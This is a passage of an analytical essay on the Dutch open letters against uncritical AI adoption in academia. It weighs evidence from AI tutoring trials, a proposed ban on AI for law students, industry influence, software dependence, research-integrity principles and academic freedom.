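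Google's stake in the result is a reason for caution, but the team registered its plan in advance and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. The uncertainty is a bigger concern, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 and the true effect could be tiny or very large. Pupils who started stronger also gained more, and the team acknowledges that educational technology often widens such gaps.

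Unlike a student using ChatGPT alone, these pupils worked in pairs on a shared device toward goals set by their teachers, then discussed as a class what they had learned. Of Gemini's messages, 76% contained guiding questions and 2% contained direct solutions. The control classrooms had their usual lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the software from that of the new lesson format.

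*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) reports a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools with Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education non-profit Khan Academy. Pupils who had Khan Academy with the tutor made small gains, similar to those of pupils who had Khan Academy without it. They seldom used the tutor, so the trial is better evidence of how hard it is to get children to use an AI tutor than of what happens when they do.

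The result that should worry universities most comes from *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026), which compared sections of the same course with and without access to an AI tutor, across 30 instructors at a US university. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, that moves a median student to about the 36th percentile. Final grades are a rougher measure than a test designed for an experiment, but students and employers care about them.

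AI tutors have also succeeded at universities, however. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites a 2025 trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class. These mixed results suggest that the label "AI tutor" predicts very little about whether a system helps students learn. None of these tutor trials tested what the letter's initiators fear most, which is students handing in work that a chatbot wrote. The Turkish experiment comes closer to testing this, and its results support their concern.

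### Notes, dictation and hard texts

The counter-letter, *Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, accuses the initiators of misunderstanding cognitive load theory. It argues that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they offload some of them, for example by taking notes, to free attention for the rest. It treats chatbots, like notebooks, as useful aids that students shouldn't rely on too heavily.

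This is right about Anna but wrong about Bram. Someone who takes notes practices understanding by deciding what matters and putting it in fewer words, a step that asking for a summary skips. The counter-letter cites a study by Giebl and colleagues titled *Answer First or Google First?* The title suggests a sensible rule for chatbots too, which is to try a problem yourself before asking.

The counter-letter is stronger on disability. It asks universities to protect tools such as text-to-speech and dictation, which let disabled students show knowledge they already have. The letter demands a ban on AI in assignments and doesn't mention these tools. A ban that covered only machine-composed text would still allow dictation. A dyslexic student who needs help putting sentences in order is a harder case, because a faculty would have to decide whether sentence order is part of what it is grading.

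Ulrich Schimmack, who writes the blog Replication Index, argues that the paper fails to distinguish critical from uncritical use, and gives examples of AI use that helps people learn. Psychologists who are weak in statistics can question a chatbot about a model and its assumptions. Undergraduates can get a summary of an article written for specialists before they read the original. Schimmack also trains students to debate with a chatbot and, as a second-language speaker of English, uses AI to polish the language so that reviewers judge the ideas rather than the fluency.

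The second-language example is the most convincing, because Schimmack already has the ideas and isn't taking an English course. How convincing the other examples are depends on what students do next. Schimmack insists that students must still read the original article. Van Laarhoven and van Vugt, however, describe law students who skip the second and third reading of a difficult judgment and ask ChatGPT for bullet points.

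Schimmack's distinction is real, and the gap between GPT Base and GPT Tutor supports it. But that gap exists because designers built safeguards into GPT Tutor. Students who had the ordinary version used it as a crutch. The advice to use AI critically is good for a professor with decades of practice, but much less useful to a student who can't yet tell a sound analysis from a plausible one. A reasonable compromise would be to let students use chatbots more freely as they show that they can work without them.

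*Invoking AI's harm to critical thinking is a weak defence for universities*, an article in Times Higher Education, objects more broadly that educators have greeted each new tool with the same complaints, from the printing press and the photocopier to calculators and databases. This is a fair warning against trusting one's alarm, but the concern about skills doesn't depend on alarm, because Bastani and colleagues measured a loss.

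### What students do and what they want

Guest and colleagues reject the idea that students are either all cheating or all in need of AI. The best figures on cheating support them. Kizilcec, Chirikov and Smirnov surveyed more than 95,000 students at twenty American research universities. Only 9% admitted to cheating with generative AI, though among daily AI users the figure was more than one in four. Some students surely cheated without admitting it, but even several times 9% would be far from all students.

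In *AI literacy is the bridge between fear and the graduates we need*, O'Brien (2026) cites surveys in which nearly 80% of students in Australia used generative AI in some form and 94% of those in the United Kingdom used it to support assessed work. Vox's *The genie is out of the bottle* draws on the magazine's survey at Radboud, the authors' home university, and calls AI an integral part of campus life.

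These numbers show how much existing AI use a complete ban would have to stop. "Support" can mean asking for an explanation of a theory, which many lecturers allow, and the letter's ban would immediately turn much of this ordinary use into misconduct. The numbers don't show that students need AI. In Turkey, the pupils who had only books and notes did better than those with GPT Base.

Guest told Radboud's communications staff that "large numbers" of students would favour banning ChatGPT and similar tools, and that "study after study" shows they want to develop critical thinking. The news item names no such study. Figures on chatbot use don't support the claim about a ban, but they can't refute it either, because a student may use a chatbot mainly to keep up with classmates and be relieved if everyone had to stop. Even a small minority of students could amount to "large numbers", so the claim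 needs a survey that asks students directly about a ban and reports the percentage.

### A precautionary ban for law students

Van Laarhoven of Tilburg University and van Vugt of Maastricht University have worked out a more detailed ban than the letter's initiators did. They proposed it in the newspaper *NRC* on 2 July 2025, five days after the letter, and defended it in the law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* that October, citing both the letter and the paper. Under their principle of *in dubio contra machina* ("when in doubt, against the machine"), law faculties would forbid generative AI unless a joint committee found a particular use demonstrably valuable and responsible.

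Their main reason is that lawyers work in language. A student who can't explain a rule without help hasn't understood it, and small differences in wording can decide whether an act is lawful. Their argument therefore applies even when a chatbot's summary is correct. They say students need their own "flying hours", including mistakes, and that nobody learns to drive by taking lessons in a self-driving car. They reply to critics who compare chatbots to calculators that a calculator doesn't think out the whole problem for its user, and that law isn't arithmetic.

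The proposal is more flexible than the letter's ban because it allows one or two courses in which students could use generative AI, much as Sparrow and Flenady would confine training in AI to separate study-skills units. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to introduce a tool, which seems fair given the American university result. But precaution also has drawbacks. A disabled student may need an answer before the committee next meets, and a good AI tutor couldn't be used until someone had tested it elsewhere.

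Limits on students' AI use are hard to enforce. Van Laarhoven and van Vugt report seeing invented sources in many student papers, and students who write incoherent exam answers but hand in neat, well-organised papers. They say teachers struggle to prove that a chatbot wrote the main text if the student denies it. They think rules that allow "sensible use" make the problem worse, because penalties are light and few offenders get caught. A clear ban would address the light penalties, but it wouldn't make chatbot use easier to prove.

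Their own comparison suggests that a ban would work where students are supervised. Exams in a controlled room exposed weak writing that had not shown in papers written at home. The Turkish pupils without chatbots also practised in class, where someone could see what they were using. No trial described here tested a ban on AI in homework, so the case for supervised work without AI is considerably stronger than the case for a homework rule. A faculty could start by giving students more supervised hours to write. The committee, by contrast, would decide for every lecturer, including any who, like Schimmack, deliberately teach with a chatbot.

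## Company influence, academic freedom and research integrity

"Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia" warns about industry capture, in which company money, products or language shape what universities study, teach, buy or say. A university that turns down every grant from an AI company can still run that company's software and repeat its phrases in a strategy document. Each form of capture needs a different remedy. For example, a professor can declare a grant at the end of an article, but a declaration doesn't address a chatbot that a software update adds to Word.

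### Research money and the tobacco comparison

Guest and colleagues compare AI companies' influence on universities to the past acceptance of "industry logics" from tobacco and petroleum. In Radboud University's news item, Guest said the tobacco industry had long cited university research it subsidised to claim that its products were healthy. Van Rooij added that the AI industry now funds a lot of academic research on AI, which similarly risks distorting what scientists know.

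Cigarette makers more often argued that the harm was unproven. In January 1954, after new studies linked smoking to lung cancer, American companies published a newspaper advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, promising to pay for research. Their joint committee then gave grants to university scientists for decades. Much of the money went to general questions about disease, and the companies could say that scientists were still studying the matter. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969.

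None of this required a scientist to fake a result, and the comparison is strongest on that point. Suppose an AI company pays for ten studies on how much faster researchers write code with a chatbot, and none on what their doctoral students fail to learn. All ten could be correct and the literature would still be lopsided. But the news item gives no figure for the industry's share of AI research funding, so it supports van Rooij's claim of a "risk" but nothing stronger.

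The comparison with tobacco fails in other ways. Cigarettes had no academic use, whereas AI has produced correct proofs in mathematics, so a university that refuses AI gives up a useful tool. The evidence consistently shows that smoking kills, while trials of AI tutors have had conflicting results. Tobacco companies also hid what they knew about the harm, and the letter's initiators offer no documents showing that AI companies have done the same. However, universities are worse off with AI in one respect, because it is harder to study independently. Any chemist could buy cigarettes and analyse the smoke without asking the manufacturer, but outsiders can't inspect the inner workings of a closed chatbot, and its owner can change it at any time.

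Disclosing a company's role in a study only partly solves the problem of company influence. Suppose an AI company and a university together ask scientists how many hours a week a chatbot saves them. Readers who see the company's name on the article can take its interest into account, but they will find it harder to notice a missing question, such as how long the scientists spend checking the chatbot's output.

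Even without the company's involvement, such a survey would be weak because the scientists would be estimating their own savings, and their answers couldn't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. Anyone who discounts Gerlich's survey for relying on self-reports should discount this one too. A better test would be to give AI to randomly chosen research groups and log the hours of groups with and without it, preferably with no seller involved.

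### Software that universities depend on

Three months before the June letter, Dutch academics started a campaign against their universities' dependence on American software. It began with the *Open letter to the Executive Board of the Radboud University* (2025), dated 10 March. Jaap-Henk Hoepman initiated this letter with Bart Jacobs and Tamar Sharon, and later helped to launch the June letter. Colleagues at Utrecht, Groningen and Amsterdam adapted the text and collected signatures until mid-April.

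Meijer and van Dijck (2025), in the Utrecht *Open letter to the Executive University Board*, point out that staff use Microsoft for email, documents, video calls and storage. Logging in depends on connections across the Atlantic. If the American government cut them, which it could, teaching and research would stop. American authorities can also demand data from American companies under the CLOUD Act, even if the servers are in Europe.

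"Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia" also argues that companies can capture research through their cloud services. When researchers move their work into a company's cloud, the company sets the conditions, and projects that run well on its systems become easier to do than others. Each move shifts research agendas slightly. Because no grant is involved, researchers have no conflict of interest to declare.

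The letters differ in how much they ask for. Meijer and van Dijck want universities to stop being consumers of these services within three years. The Groningen *Open letter to the Executive University Board* (Campbell-Verduyn, Gstrein and colleagues, 2025) calls for an end to the dependence in the same period, and collected more than 500 declarations of support. The Amsterdam version, AlgoSoc's *Open letter to the Executive University Board* (2025), asks only to "significantly reduce" it, and had 54 signatories on 14 April. Thousands of staff across the country signed, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch universities call for reduced dependence on Big Tech*.

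On 9 July 2025 Margot van der Starre replied on behalf of Utrecht's executive board, twelve weeks after the date by which Meijer and van Dijck had wanted signatures. Radboud's board had still not replied to the June letter's initiators a year after they wrote. The spring letters were probably easier to answer. They mention AI only as another feature Microsoft and Google have added to their office software, and someone who uses a chatbot every day could sign them without contradiction.

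They also come with practical proposals, such as running a mail server and using Nextcloud, open-source software for storing and sharing files. Hoepman told Vox, in *Call to Executive Board*, that Radboud's science faculty already has its own mail server, which "works fine", and that the whole university could copy it. But a faculty with many computer scientists is well placed to do this. Dutch universities have since set up a committee on digital autonomy, as Techzine's *Dutch universities form committee for digital autonomy* reports, but many of their trials of alternatives depend on temporary subsidies.

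Staying with the big suppliers costs money too. California State University spent $17 million on OpenAI while issuing layoff notices and cutting whole programmes, according to *The False Choice Between Meaning and Accountability in Higher Education* (2025), citing an essay by Ronald Purser. That doesn't prove that the chatbot contract caused the cuts, but if a board says it can't afford its own servers, it is fair to ask what it pays the big suppliers.

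### Company language and the case against commodification

Companies' influence on the language used about AI is harder to trace than their funding or software. The scientists who wrote to Ursula von der Leyen could point to executives who had said much the same about human-level AI before the Commission's president did. But a dean who writes that the faculty must not be "left behind" may not have taken the phrase from company marketing. The open letter also accuses companies of falsely claiming that students are lazy or can't write, but gives no example.

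One way to test a policy for borrowed language is to rewrite it without the sales terms. "Staff should embrace generative AI to stay competitive" becomes "Staff should use Microsoft's text generator so that we do as well as other universities." The second version makes a reader ask what staff would use it for and how anyone would know whether it helped. If the policy answers those questions well, the original wording did little harm.

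Dagmar Monett, one of the paper's co-authors, had made a broader case against company influence before the letter appeared. In *Against the Commodification of Education*, Monett and Paquet (2025) argue that education should remain a public good, not a commodity that companies exploit for profit. They object that AI companies built their systems from people's work without permission and have close ties with schools and universities. They also list ethical, environmental, legal and technological problems. They argue that adoption is not inevitable and describe not using AI in education as "an act of resistance".

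The article's subtitle, *if harms then not AI*, compresses the argument into a conditional. Written out, it might run:

1. If a technology does harms of these kinds, education should not use it.
2. AI does harms of these kinds.
3. Education should therefore not use AI.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Taken literally, the first premise would rule out much of what most classrooms use, because these things cause harms of the kinds that Monett and Paquet list. Laptops contain metals from dangerous mines, search engines collect data about students, and commercial publishers profit from articles that publicly funded academics write.

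They could weaken the premise so that it forbids only tools whose harms outweigh their benefits. That would allow the laptop, but they would also have to weigh the benefits of each AI product, and some products would probably pass. The objections about permission and company profit would not apply to a small model that a university trained on licensed texts and ran on its own computers. Or they could accept that the argument applies to more than AI. Downes drew that conclusion from a similar complaint about OpenAI, writing that commodification is a concern "with or without AI" and is really about the privatisation of education.

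The second reply fits the title of their article better and would put them on the same side as the Groningen and Utrecht letters. But then their argument is about what universities buy from companies in general, with AI only the latest example. Monett and Paquet also make a more modest demand, that schools and universities consider the harms carefully before they bring AI in. None of these counterexamples undermines that demand, since it would be a sensible rule for laptops too.

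### Five principles and 200 interviews

For research, the paper has a more precise standard. It takes five principles from the Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which Dutch universities have adopted, and applies them to AI:

- **Honesty:** researchers disclose their use of AI and make no unfounded claims about what it can do.
- **Scrupulousness:** they use only products with well-specified functions that someone has validated for the scientific task at hand.
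- **Transparency:** the technology is open source, and others can reproduce the computation.
- **Independence:** AI companies' agendas do not bias the research, and researchers declare possible conflicts of interest.
- **Responsibility:** the use does not harm people, animals or the environment, or break the law on matters such as privacy and copyright.

Suppose a sociologist has recorded 200 interviews with nurses and wants to mark every passage about understaffing. Researchers call this coding, and it can take months. The sociologist could upload the transcripts to a closed commercial chatbot, or use a university computer to run an open-weight model, which is a trained model that its developer lets anyone download.

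| Principle | Closed commercial chatbot | Open-weight model on a university computer |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Met if the article discloses the use | Met if the article discloses the use |
| Scrupulousness | Broken without a validation, which an update can undo | Broken without a validation, which stays good while the model stays the same |
| Transparency | Broken | Partly met |
| Independence | In doubt, since the company controls access and versions | Mostly met |
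| Responsibility | Broken if transcripts leave the university without a proper basis | Privacy largely protected; objections about training data and energy remain |

Two people could validate the model's labels by coding 20 of the interviews by hand and comparing the results. But if 10% of the passages are about understaffing, a useless model that never applies the label still agrees with the human coders 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the useless model both are 0.9, so kappa is zero.

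With the open-weight model, the sociologist can archive the exact version and settings, and a colleague can run the same analysis in five years. But the developer has usually not published the training data, so the model does not meet the paper's demand for open source. The same demand would rule out the commercial statistics packages that social scientists have used for decades. The paper is stricter here than the draft of the code's new version, *Conceptversie NGWI 2026* (2025), which was published for comment in September 2025. The draft requires that at least fellow researchers be able to check the research process, and that researchers give good reasons for keeping any part closed.

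The draft has a rule very close to the paper's principle of scrupulousness. Erasmus Magazine's *New code of conduct for researchers* (2025) translates it as "Only use technologies whose functionality is known and scientifically validated." The magazine comments that this won't be easy because it is hard to say which sources a chatbot has used or how it processed the data. A model that has passed a test against human coders meets the rule if "functionality" means what a program does. If the word means how the program works inside, no current LLM meets the rule, even when it runs on a university computer.

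The drafters note that the meaning of "AI" keeps changing, so they write rules for technologies in general, which avoids a problem that the letter has. The code covers research, and students' coursework can't normally lead to an integrity complaint, so the five principles give the letter little direct support for a ban on AI in assignments. The new code was due in early 2026, but questions asked that April in the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, still treated the 2018 version as the one in force.

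### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

The interview example assumes that the chatbot company has no interest in nurses. In biology, a company can both supply a laboratory and compete with it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents, copies of the model that carry out tasks by themselves, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. It said they had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes.

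Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Mestre thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them, according to a New York Times report published in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

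Both accounts could be true. Two groups that search the same kind of data can find the same thing, as scientists did long before chatbots. But the Copenhagen researchers can't check, because only Anthropic can inspect its training data and access records. They have to take the company's word on a question in which it has a stake. The paper's principle of transparency is most persuasive here, and it holds even if Anthropic did nothing wrong. The question would not have come up if the researchers had used a model running on a university computer.

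The draft code already covers a similar case by barring reviewers from passing on the contents of someone else's unpublished manuscript, including through software, without explicit permission. Researchers may still upload their own unpublished work, though after this dispute some will think more carefully before doing so.

### Academic freedom and the ban

Both the letter's initiators and their critics invoke academic freedom. In this debate, the term covers at least three claims: a teacher's freedom to refuse AI, a colleague's freedom to use it, and a university's independence from companies.

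A teacher's freedom to refuse is the easiest to defend, because a lecturer who marks essays without a chatbot takes nothing from colleagues who use one. In *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), which had 1,189 signatures by late November 2025, teachers from several countries pledge not to use generative AI for marking, feedback or course design, and ask their institutions to honour their right to refuse. The draft integrity code would give researchers some backing, since institutions would have to make sure that staff can avoid technologies that don't meet its standards. The freedom is limited when a disabled student needs dictation or text-to-speech, because the teacher's refusal would then disadvantage the student.

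A colleague who wants to use AI seems to have the same freedom. The counter-letter asks universities to let professors rethink their teaching, whether this leads them to use more AI or less. But Guest and van Rooij have written that "ultimately, contemporary AI is research misconduct", arguing that invented output resembles fabrication and patchwork text resembles plagiarism. In Replication Index's *Is Using AI in Science Really "Research Misconduct"?* (2025), Schimmack replies that uncritical use of anything in science is a problem, and that uncritical use of statistics produces false positives. Schimmack has the stronger argument. Under the draft code, misconduct normally means that a researcher fabricated, falsified or plagiarised something. Publishing data that a chatbot invented fits this definition, but using a chatbot to label 200 interviews does not if the researcher discloses this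 and validates the labels.

The ban the letter demands covers student assignments but not research. It still conflicts with the colleague's freedom, because a lecturer could no longer set an exercise in which students question a chatbot and mark its mistakes. The conflict is sharper because the letter's fourth demand is for staff to be free to enforce the initiators' principles "in our classrooms", which each lecturer could do without a ban on everyone else.

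The initiators' best answer starts from their comparison with essay mills. Academic freedom has never included a right to ignore professional standards, so it doesn't entitle lecturers to accept bought essays or invented data. If a chatbot's essay belongs in the same category, a ban takes away nothing lecturers were entitled to. The initiators can add that the present situation isn't neutral, since software companies and purchasing departments have already made chatbots available to every student.

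This answer is good for an essay that a chatbot wrote and a student handed in, but much weaker for the exercise in finding a chatbot's mistakes, where the student does the work and deceives nobody. Academics also plainly disagree about AI, though they agree about essay mills. It also matters who decides. *Academic Freedom and Digital Autonomy* (2025), a working paper from the University of Groningen, argues that academic freedom requires autonomy for individuals, for academics collectively and for the institution. A department that votes for a ban after a debate exercises collective autonomy. The letter asks executive boards to impose a ban, although its initiators object when AI is imposed from above in the same way.

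A university's independence from companies can also conflict with a researcher's freedom, for example if the board cancels Copilot while the researcher relies on it. A compromise is easier to find here, because the university could run an open-weight model on its own machines for staff who want one, and no one else would have to use it. The letter's first demand, on university software, mentions only companies, so it is unclear whether the initiators would accept this.
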